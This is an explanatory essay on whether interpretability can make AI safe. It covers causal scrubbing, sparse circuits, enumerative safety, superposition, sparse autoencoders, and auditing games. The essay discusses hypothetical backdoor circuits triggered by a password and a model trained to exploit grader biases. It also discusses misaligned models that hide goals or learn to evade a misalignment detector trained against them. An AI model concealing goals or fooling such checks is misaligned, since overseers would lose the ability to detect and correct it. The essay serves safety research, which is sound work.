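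Gao and colleagues summarise causal scrubbing as two conditions. First, any two values with the same supposed meaning must be interchangeable. To test this, the researchers replace the second neuron's value with its value from another program that opened a string with a double quote. If the model stops choosing a double quote, the value must also have carried other information. Second, anything irrelevant can take any value it has on ordinary text. They test this by replacing the activations outside the circuit with activations from unrelated text. If the model can no longer close the string correctly, the circuit is missing something that matters.

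Gao's team used a weaker test, which froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. This can hide interference from the rest of the network. For example, if some part is at +10 on half of all text and −10 on the other half, its average is zero, and freezing it there removes any interference it would normally cause. Using values from random text would bring the interference back. The team found that even the second condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to meet than its own test, and the team's circuits met the first condition only on some tasks. The team argues that the weaker test is still informative, because freezing parts at unrealistic values should harm a circuit more often than help it. It also checked that removing only the circuit made the model perform much worse on these tasks.

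### What a perfect score would leave open

A perfect score on causal scrubbing would show that the explanation included everything that affected the model's measured performance on the tested inputs, but not that anybody understood the explanation. Researchers could get a perfect score by offering the network itself as the explanation. If they claimed that every part of it matters and that no two values mean the same thing, the test would replace nothing. A score therefore means little without some measure of how simple the explanation is.

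An explanation could also score almost perfectly and still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a hidden circuit affects one token in a million, and leaving it out of the explanation adds ten nats to the loss there. A nat is the usual unit of loss, and ten of them reduce the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 22,000. Yet the average loss would rise by only 0.00001 nats per token. When Gao's team simplified one part of its quote-closing circuit, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, which the team reasonably considered small. That standard is suitable for checking how a model closes strings, but it could miss a circuit that caused harm once in a million tokens. If the test text never activated the hidden circuit, or if the circuit did nothing to help the model predict text, an explanation could leave it out and still get a perfect score.

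Performance may also become a less reliable guide as models grow. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output a great deal, while GPT-4 might still get many common tokens roughly right with only 5% of its circuits left. Bushnaq offers this as a possibility, not an experimental result.

### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues tried to make the problem easier by changing how they trained the network. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code but forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so a neuron could use only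 a few connections.

The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program. In one, it had to close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it had to keep track of whether a variable held a set or a string. For each task, an algorithm removed as much of the model as it could, leaving a circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

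Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quote-closing circuit had 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and nine connections between them. As described above, one neuron detected a quote and another classified it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that this circuit could do the task with the rest of the model removed, and that the model failed when researchers deleted the circuit's connections.

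The team interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. One determined whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two. The model detected opening brackets, averaged the signal over all the text so far, and closed two brackets if the average was high enough. If two opening brackets each count as 1, the average is 0.1 after 20 tokens but only 0.01 after 200, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The team tested longer lists, and the model made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

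In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a well-known circuit from the small version of GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or at least 1,500 channels, and it does not explain the layers of neurons between the heads. Gao says his team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours his team, as he partly acknowledges, because they trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing model.

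If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. A larger model can improve on both, but the team has found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. Researchers could reduce some of this by improving their methods. But today's chips are built to multiply large blocks of numbers, and the team thinks networks with scattered non-zero weights will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. It does not expect to train frontier models this way, or to use the method to interpret existing ones fully.

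OpenAI says that large parts of the computation in even these small models remain uninterpreted. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This means nobody has an explanation of a language model that would pass the strictest available test, although researchers have learned something, since the prediction about long lists was correct. Gao wants researchers to move to stricter measures as their methods improve, and thinks they could eventually produce an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He accepts that understanding networks fully might be impossible.

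### The hidden-structure objection

A commenter on Gao's essay considered several versions of the goal and thought full understanding was probably impossible. If it means that a person can answer any question about an AI system without handing the question to another system, the person would have to know too much, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any human could hold.

The commenter argued that a perfect answer to even one question would depend on the whole model, so a person with plenty of time for each question still couldn't study only the parts that seem relevant. Suppose the question is whether the model will always close a double-quoted string with a double quote. The quote-closing circuit suggests that it will, but another circuit might override it when the string contains a particular password. The person would need to show that no such circuit exists anywhere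 in the network.

Gao could lower the demand further and ask only for good arguments that fall short of proof but are still more reliable than those from partial methods. The commenter had once been more optimistic about this but had since seen practical difficulties. In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one, which can make an important part look irrelevant. Some attention heads also make the answer that the rest of the network favours less likely. The commenter also saw little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for good but incomplete arguments. The commenter wanted most of this research to continue and objected mainly to presenting a probably impossible goal as its purpose.

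A defender of full understanding could reply that checking a detail is easier than understanding it. A programmer who wants to know what can change a variable can search for every line that changes it and read only those, without reading the rest of the program. The answer depends on the entire program, as the commenter says, but a computer can do most of the checking.

Sparse networks make this kind of search more practical, because a weight of zero transmits nothing. The main parts of the quote-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Somebody looking for an override could start with the other 32 and follow them back. Gao's team was optimistic that researchers could understand this circuit without first choosing a task for it. But the parts of the bracket-counting circuit, including some that the team left out of the simplified version,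 have 1,500 connections, and the team thought these would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

In a dense network, almost every connection transmits something, so a search would exclude very little. Suppose 10,000 connections can each shift an output by 0.001. Their combined effect will usually be around 0.1 if they shift it in random directions, but 10 if they all shift it the same way. To rule out an override, researchers would have to show that the connections never line up like this on any input, which may require much of the understanding that the search was supposed to make unnecessary. The reply therefore works for networks designed to be searchable, but the objection is still strong for the models that companies deploy.

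### Finding a goal and ruling one out

Developers can discover that a model has a dangerous goal without understanding the network fully, on any of these definitions. They need to find one part of the network that represents the goal and show that it affects what the model does. They don't need to know how the model closes quotation marks or recognises dogs. If the goal involves only a tiny part of the network, they may have to understand only that part.

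To show that a model has no dangerous goal, researchers have to rule one out in every part of the network, and the hidden-structure objection applies in full. An average score cannot do this, and a proof would need a formal definition of the goal. Readable code would be more useful, but only if people could recognise dangerous code when they read it. Enumerative safety, the hope of checking a complete list of a model's features, has the same limitation.

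Safety requires complete answers to only a few questions about a model, such as whether it would ever try to disable the people overseeing it. Developers may never need to know why it prefers one synonym to another. Even so, a complete answer to just one safety question may depend on nearly all of the network.

Gao and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach: explaining a dense model only on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as text involving deception or the pursuit of goals. They would train a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In an early experiment, they changed the sparse model's record of which type of quote had opened a string and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment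 on a different task had a weaker effect. The team thinks this approach could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

The explanation would apply only to the range of text that the researchers had chosen. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asked whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of the data but no single explanation for all of it. Developers could perhaps work with a collection of local explanations if together they covered every input the model would receive after deployment. A model that concealed a goal would be most dangerous in a situation that none of the explanations covered.

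## Listing every feature to rule out dangerous behaviour

Enumerative safety is the hope of ruling out dangerous behaviour by listing and checking every feature in a network. A complete list would cover every situation the network might meet, including ones nobody had thought to study, so researchers who had checked every feature would, in a sense, have checked everything the network could do. In 2023, Olah called enumerative safety a kind of "north star" for his team's research at Anthropic, but warned that it had a significant chance of not working.

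### What a complete list would show

In "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", a section of their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, but said it was unclear how anyone could show this. They explained that a complete list of the model's features would allow statements that begin "for every feature in this network".

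The simplest statement of this kind would be that no feature represents deception. But the team points out that this isn't quite the right claim, because a model that has to represent the world will also represent its unpleasant parts. A model could hardly summarise *Othello* without representing Iago's lies. A deception feature may therefore be harmless, depending on which circuits use it. Researchers would want to show something more like this:

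for every feature f on the list, if f represents deception, then f takes no part in circuit C,

where C might be the circuit that decides what to tell the user. For this they would need a complete list, a correct account of what each feature represents, and a map of how the features affect one another. The map could be far larger than the list. Two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion possible connections between them.

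The phrase "enumerative safety" appears in a late 2022 post by Conjecture, a London AI safety company, but not in the "Strategic Picture". The post summarised discussions among interpretability researchers and attributed the hope to people at Anthropic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also credits Elhage and colleagues, and describes enumerative safety as an "ambitious dream" of a guarantee against behaviours such as deception. So the idea came from Anthropic, but it is not clear who coined the phrase.

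Conjecture's version was less demanding. Researchers might check a random sample of features, or investigate only the parts of a model that matter most for safety. Sampling would work well for common faults. If researchers checked 3,000 randomly chosen features and found no faults, the rule of three would give them 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all features were faulty. But if the model had ten million features, up to 10,000 could still be faulty, and a dangerous circuit might need only a few.

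### Five features in two dimensions

If every neuron stood for one feature, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. Superposition prevents this because it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. The toy network, for example, represents five features in two dimensions.

Each state of a layer with two activations can be drawn as a point on a plane. The network can represent five features as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, so that neighbouring arrows are 72° apart. When only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the state is at the tip of its arrow. To read off a feature, the network computes how far the state extends along that feature's arrow. This state extends 1 along feature 1's own arrow, cos 72° (about 0.31) along each neighbouring arrow, and cos 144° (about −0.81) along each of the other two.

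The network therefore picks up faint traces of two features that are not there. It can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero. This leaves only feature 1, at a reduced strength of 0.69. Lengthening the arrows to 1.2 and raising the threshold from 0.31 to about 0.45 returns the reading to 1. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks similarly used longer arrows and a slight threshold.

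The method fails when the wrong features occur together:

| Features present | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1, after the threshold | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3, after the threshold | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both present, the network misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. Changing the threshold would not help, because the two arrows add up to exactly the point that feature 2 alone would produce at a strength of 0.62.

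Superposition is worthwhile only if such combinations are rare. If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together about 2% of the time. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together 81% of the time. This fits the toy networks' behaviour, since they stored more features as the features became rarer. They went from storing two features to storing four, in two pairs of opposite arrows, when each feature was absent 80% of the time. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five in a pentagon.

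The team thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks but was much less sure about the neat geometry. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) later examined seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It found many neurons in the early layers that each responded to a large number of unrelated word sequences. It also found that the models represented some features by combining several of these neurons.

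In a layer with superposition, researchers can no longer tell from the number of neurons how long the list should be. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Researchers also can't identify one feature, remove its direction and then look for the next. Removing the direction of feature 1 from the pentagon, for example, leaves a single line on which the arrows for features 2 and 3 point the same way. Even a simple check becomes less reliable, because an input might resemble earlier examples of deception only because it contains an unrelated feature with a neighbouring arrow. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that the impact of this research on safety would increasingly seem to depend on superposition.

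### Building models without superposition, or decoding it

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to list every feature despite this. Developers could build models without superposition, researchers could work out the feature directions after training, or they could combine the two by training models with less superposition and then decoding what remained.

In a toy model, penalising activity in the hidden layer during training easily gets rid of superposition. A large language model would probably lose much more performance, because it stores many features that it rarely needs. The team noted, for example, that language models knew about several of the paper's authors, who presumably came up less than once in a million tokens. One possible way to reduce the loss is to divide a network into specialised blocks and run only a few at a time, so that it can have more neurons for the same amount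 of computation. Neurons for German text, for example, need not run on French text.

Anthropic had already tried changing the network. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the function that determines how active each neuron is with one that lets strong activations suppress weak ones. It turns the activations (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and reduces a feature spread evenly over four neurons to a quarter of its strength. This favours giving a feature its own neuron. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

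The change made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The team restored performance by rescaling the activations afterwards, but this seems to have let other features stay hidden in weak activations and be amplified later. For instance, one neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after the rescaling it also responded weakly to many unrelated things. The team considered the new design an improvement overall, but warned that it could make researchers wrongly believe they understood all the features. That would be especially harmful to enumerative safety, which depends on listing every feature.

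The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and look for an overcomplete basis, a set of more directions than there are dimensions, such as the five arrows in the pentagon. This doesn't harm the model's performance, but researchers have to guess how many directions to look for, and the features they find no longer correspond to visible parts of the network. Training doesn't help either, whereas in a model trained to avoid superposition, interference between features pushes towards less superposition. For a large model, the team imagined starting with a table of millions of neurons by billions of examples, and perhaps looking for a thousand times as many features as neurons.

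A hybrid approach could reduce superposition slightly and leave researchers to decode the rest. If training has found the amount of superposition that works best, a small reduction should barely affect performance, just as a short step from the top of a rounded hill barely changes a walker's height. The sparse networks that OpenAI trained in 2025 were a later and more drastic attempt to change the model. Most of the effort at Anthropic went into decoding ordinary models.

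### The sparse autoencoder

The main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations x from one layer of a model and produces a longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c,

where each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns and c is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

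‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. Without it, the autoencoder's output wouldn't have to match the model's activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. They also have to limit the length of the directions, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

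In the pentagon, the point that feature 2 produces at a strength of 0.62 has at least two exact explanations: feature 2 alone, with a penalty of 0.62λ, or features 1 and 3 at full strength, with a penalty of 2λ. The lower penalty favours feature 2, which is usually right if the features are rare but wrong whenever 1 and 3 occurred together. The penalty therefore builds in an assumption about the model that researchers cannot confirm just by observing that the autoencoder found sparse features.

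The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a single feature is present with strength s, the autoencoder records the strength f that minimises (s − f)² + λf, which is f = s − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, it records a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and misses anything weaker than 0.1. Lowering λ would recover some weak features, but more features would be active at once, so the explanation of each input would be longer. Later designs reduce this problem but still face a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

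Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from late 2022, tested the method on artificial activations built from known features. This very simple method recovered the features, contrary to some of the researchers' initial expectations. The test was useful because they could compare the autoencoder's list with the correct one, which nobody has for a real language model.

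### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on activations from eight billion data points, and studied one set of 4,096 features in detail. Anthropic reported that the features were largely the same in different models, and that artificially activating one changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. The method worked on this very small model, but a major concern was that it might not work on a large one.

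*Scaling Monosemanticity* addressed that concern in May 2024. Anthropic trained three autoencoders, with about one million, four million and 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Some of the features concerned unsafe code, bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking and dangerous information. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that they also influenced the model's outputs in corresponding ways. But it says that their existence alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would have to examine the circuits they belong to. This is the caveat from 2022 applied to a real model. The paper also says it does not show that any feature is useful for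 safety.

About 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it came up in the data. An autoencoder's set of features, usually called a dictionary, was more likely than not to include a concept only if the concept appeared at least about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of features in use. If that pattern continued, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens, and a hidden plan might be rarer still.

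The team thought it had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contained. It expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Claude did. In 2024, after training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI similarly thought that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

In 2025, Anthropic moved from listing features to drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others while a model answered one particular prompt, as in the example about Dallas and Austin. The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure measures how often the method helped with prompts they had chosen, not how much of the model they understood, and even a successful graph left out part of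 the computation. Explaining one answer at a time also does not bring researchers much closer to a claim about every possible answer.

### What a longer list could still miss

Researchers can measure how much the features leave out by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and testing how well the model then works. When they did this with the 16 million features, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

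A larger dictionary can also split one feature from a smaller dictionary into several more specific ones. Anthropic described the number of features as a "knob" that changes the resolution at which researchers see the model. *Softmax Linear Units* had reported a similar split in neurons. A neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model became several neurons in a larger one, each for a particular character. Likewise, a small dictionary might contain one feature for deception, while a larger one might separate lies in fiction from lies to the user. Researchers using the smaller dictionary could see the feature become active while the model wrote a novel, conclude that it was harmless, and miss that it also becomes active when the model lies to the user.

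Anthropic's researchers considered two possibilities. One is that there is no correct number of features. The other, more hopeful one is that true features exist and a dictionary of the wrong size shows them more coarsely or more finely, in which case a partial list could still be informative. Under either possibility, researchers would still need a way to decide when to stop listing features.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the list of features is complete either. In the two-dimensional example, four arrows pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point on the sheet exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero. But if feature 1 points right, this list contains only one of the five real features. The sparsity penalty makes such a list less likely but doesn't rule it out. Researchers also can't use the error to detect features that never become active in the text they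 use.

Some of what a model does may not take the form of features. Conjecture warned that networks might use the same direction to represent different things at different strengths. If a strength of 1 meant one thing and a strength of 3 meant another, researchers could list the direction, describe only what it means at low strength, and wrongly conclude that the model was safe. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also raises the possibility that networks build representations by composition, without separate features.

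*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions the assumption behind this strategy. In an older example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a programmer said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful, since opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program represented that rule. The habit came from the way the program's parts worked together. If a language model's tendency to mislead people arose the same way, a complete list of the model's features would not include it. Researchers would have to find it in the circuits or in the model's behaviour.

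Somebody would then have to read the list, and at one minute per feature, the 12 million features in use in Claude's largest dictionary would take about 100 years of full-time work. That dictionary covered only one layer. *Softmax Linear Units* had pointed out that even if teams of contractors explained every neuron in a model like GPT-3, people would still need some way to organise the results before making claims about the whole model. Olah hoped that repeated patterns like those in image networks would help.

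Other AI systems could do much of the work of reading a model's features. Olah thought this might be the best way forward, but he preferred a method that people could carry out themselves. He compared automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, whose computer proof no person can follow. He was more worried about whether people could trust the AI that did the checking. Ways around this problem might fail in the same circumstances as other safety measures, in which case interpretability would add less protection than it seemed to.

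A complete list may still be possible despite these difficulties. Dictionaries grew from thousands of features to tens of millions in less than a year, and researchers found real structure in them. But nobody had a way to measure how much was missing. In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete understanding and turned to work it could test on practical tasks.

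### Why Anthropic wanted a complete list

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to list every feature in a network because they hoped to catch "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody has thought to look for. A probe for deception can find deception, but it will not reveal some other dangerous behaviour that its designers never considered. Researchers who go through everything in the network do not have to guess what to look for. In explaining their aim, Elhage and colleagues did not argue that people would have only one try.

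In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah gave a related reason for starting with small parts of a network. Researchers who look for something specific can easily find misleading evidence of it. For example, they might train a probe on one layer of an image network to test whether the layer detects dogs' heads. The probe may succeed even if the layer detects only snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. Researchers could avoid this mistake by identifying what the layer computes.

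Olah also had a mathematical reason to look for features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, he observed that the number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand the network by going through them all. Programmers face the same problem with ordinary software, and they solve it by reading the code, which is finite. They can read it because the computer's memory is divided into variables with separate meanings, and Olah wanted features to do the same for neural networks. This reason would apply even if AI posed no danger, and he wrote in 2023 that the beauty of what was inside networks would make the research worthwhile in a world with less pressing safety concerns.

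None of these reasons requires a failure to be irreversible, and some don't require a complete list. Half a list could reveal many unknown unknowns, just as a programmer can learn a lot from half of a program. The list must be complete to support a worst-case claim, such as that a model will *never* lie, because a single missing feature could make the claim false. Olah called his idea for supporting such claims vague and highly speculative, and he did not explain why safety requires "never" rather than "very rarely". One possible explanation is that there is only one critical try, but the worst case can also matter when people would survive the failure.

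## Finding misalignment when the model cannot be retrained

Developers who cannot list every feature of a model may still find something wrong in the part they can read. If they find it before release, they can respond while the model is still harmless.

### A second attempt before deployment

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Hubinger, lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could help with safety. The first is a "mulligan", the chance to discard a model that fails inspection and train another. The developers would still have failed, but they would have lost only a training run. Ideally, they would keep auditing as they built more capable systems rather than wait until just before deployment.

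The mulligan works only if the model is not trying to deceive the tools, so Hubinger expected it to help mainly with more standard problems, such as a model that has learned the wrong goal but does not hide it. Good testing could also reveal many of these problems.

A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* pointed out that in Yudkowsky's historical cases, a better understanding of one component, such as the valve on the Mars Observer, might have prevented the loss, although nobody knew beforehand which component needed attention. The commenter asked whether interpretability could help with AI in the same way. Someone replied that it could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. This was probably Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, since the question seems to respond to his comment about several critical tries.

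Another commenter replied that the company would keep going anyway, because otherwise OpenAI would catch up. On this view, interpretability changes what happens in the short term but not the final outcome. Even if the tools worked perfectly, the objection questions whether anybody has a good second attempt to make and whether they will take it.

### Auditing games

A second attempt helps little if the tools miss most faults. Olah's team, then at OpenAI, measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a neural network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher, given only the altered network, has to use interpretability tools to work out exactly what the first one did, without looking at the network's mistakes. The team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably rather than by luck. Olah hoped that success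 at finding faults planted by an opponent would carry over to real alignment problems.

Such games can help estimate an audit's sensitivity, which a pass rate alone does not show. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the evaluation has a sensitivity of 60% rather than 99%. Suppose 97% of a large group of models pass and the evaluation never raises a false alarm. At 99% sensitivity, about one in 3,200 of the models that pass is misaligned, compared with about one in 49 at 60% sensitivity.

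The best-known game with a language model is the one Anthropic published in March 2025, using the variant of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of automated graders. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data, so their success is not evidence for interpretability alone. The results suggest that outside auditors who can only talk to a model are at a serious disadvantage.

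Three successes out of three are also compatible with a fairly low success rate. If each team had a 37% chance of finding the goal, all three would succeed about one time in 20. Because they all examined the same model, the result is better evidence of how easy that goal was to find than of how easy hidden goals are to find in general. To learn how often auditors raise false alarms, researchers would also have to give them some models with no planted goal, without telling them which.

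Auditing games measure detection, not repair. The researcher who taught a network to mistake pets for rifles still has the original network and can go back to it. If a goal arises on its own during training, the only versions without it may be earlier, less capable ones from the same run.

### What another training run is worth

If there is no clean version, developers can discard the model and train a new one. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* calculates the benefit in an example where developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, each of which produces a misaligned model 90% of the time. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. They pick an idea at random, train a model and test it, discarding any model that fails and trying another idea until one passes. That model has a 50% chance of being aligned,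 compared with 10% for an untested model.

With a slightly better test, which wrongly flags only 5% of aligned models, the formula for a clean audit gives about a 49% chance that the accepted model is misaligned. This figure is the same whether the first model passes or the twentieth, as long as each new model is an independent draw. The developers apply the same test to each model, so a misaligned one is as likely to pass on the last attempt as on the first.

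More attempts do change how likely the developers are to end up with something to release:

| Most models they will train | Accept an aligned model | Accept a misaligned model | Accept nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 10 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| No limit | 51% | 49% | 0% |

Developers who train one model and give up if it fails the test have a 9% chance of releasing a misaligned one. If they keep training new models until one passes, the chance is 49%. This is still much safer than releasing an untested model, but each retry adds risk because it could produce a misaligned model that passes. If release is a critical try, stopping is the safest response to a failed test.

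The draws are also unlikely to be independent. A commenter on the post expects either that alignment is fairly easy and many of the ideas work, or that it is hard and almost none do. Suppose two cases are equally likely: each idea has a 20% chance of working, or none of them can work. The overall success rate is still 10%, so a first model that passes still has a 49% chance of being misaligned. But ten failures in a row make it much more likely that nothing on the list works. If the eleventh model then passes, the chance that it is misaligned is about 82%. After ten failed training runs, a company would probably be relieved to see a pass, but it should be more suspicious of that pass than if the first model had passed.

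If the developers learned enough from the rejected models to raise the next idea's success rate to 50%, the chance that an accepted model was misaligned would fall from 49% to under 10%. Adding a second test of the same quality would instead lower it to about 9%, provided that the two tests made unrelated mistakes. They might not, because a model hiding its misalignment could fool both. Testing also helps little in the post's own example, where only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Testing then raises the chance of getting an aligned model to just 2%.

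### Yudkowsky's two objections

Yudkowsky's first objection is that finding a bad plan does not show anyone how to build a stronger system without one. This is a reason to doubt that developers can learn that much from a rejected model. Elsewhere in the list that MIRI republished, he says there is no known general way to put a particular property inside a system, rather than just shape its observable behaviour, or to verify that the property is there. If he is right, a developer who finds a bad plan knows that this model is unsafe but has little idea what to do differently next time, and the next model is close to another random draw.

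He also sets a deadline, because he thinks several developers would reach the same point within about two years of the leader. If DeepMind refused to run the dangerous system, for example, he writes that Facebook AI Research would destroy the world two years later. In his view, the refusal would only let people die "with more dignity".

Olah's second hope for interpretability was a possible answer to the first half of this. He thought that if researchers understood why their models worked, they could design them deliberately instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scored well. They would then understand how their systems fail and how to prevent it. An audit that revealed which part of training had produced the bad plan would be far more useful than one that only revealed the plan. But this requires much deeper understanding than detection does. Developers can reject a model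 after finding one incriminating mechanism, but to design a better one they need to know how training creates such mechanisms, and the auditing games did not test for that knowledge.

His second objection, that training against a detector also selects for thoughts it misses, applies to developers who keep the model and train it until the detector stops flagging it. The example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the worst case. Suppose every misaligned model that fails the test is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. If developers penalise failure during training, training can make the small change needed to pass without changing the model's goal. Of 100 models trained this way, all might pass while 90 were still misaligned, and the developers would see no sign that the test had lost its value.

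The post compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first passer-by gets a translation from ChatGPT and collects the money. Both use the same test, but only Bob gives people a reason and an opportunity to prepare for it.

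The post concludes that training against a misalignment detector is doomed, but that using one to accept or reject finished models is a good idea. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, argues that this division is too sharp. Almost anything developers train on is somehow connected to alignment, so ordinary training already includes many imperfect measures of it. Some measures are better used in training, and others are better kept for testing. A commenter added that developers have a limited budget for retraining, and that a stricter final test often passes fewer models. In the example above, they would need to train between five and six models on average before one passed, which may be more than anybody can afford with the largest models.

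Olah was more open to using interpretability in training, which was the third of his hopes. Developers could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, like teachers asking students to show their work. But he and his co-authors warned that if they were not careful, a model trained to look right in their interface might learn to fool them. Their warning came several years before Yudkowsky's similar objection, but they saw the problem as a danger to manage rather than a reason to avoid the method.

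Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that developers could use a misalignment detector to study ways of preventing or removing misalignment, and that this would be more useful the harder the detector was to evade. It is hard to tell whether a change has worked. If the detector stops flagging the model after a new round of training, the model may have lost the bad goal or may have started to represent it differently. A second detector that nobody has used for training or selection could help to distinguish the two, but it becomes a less independent check each time developers change their method because of its results.

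The two objections apply to different responses, and neither makes it pointless to find the fault. If developers train the model against the alarm, they may hide the fault. If they discard the model instead, they avoid most of that risk but may not know how to make a better one.

### Responding without retraining

Developers can still withhold the model, restrict what it does, warn others, or steer it by changing its activations while it runs. These responses differ greatly in cost, so they should require different amounts of evidence. A response is worth its cost if

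q × B > C,

where q is the probability that the model is misaligned, B is the harm that the response would prevent if it were, and C is what the response costs. Suppose that releasing a misaligned model would do 100 units of harm. The other numbers here are also illustrative:

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the model is misaligned | Worth doing if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 10 | 100 | 10% |
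| Restrict it to narrow uses | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Steer it away from the fault | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Warn other developers | 0.2 | 10 | 2% |

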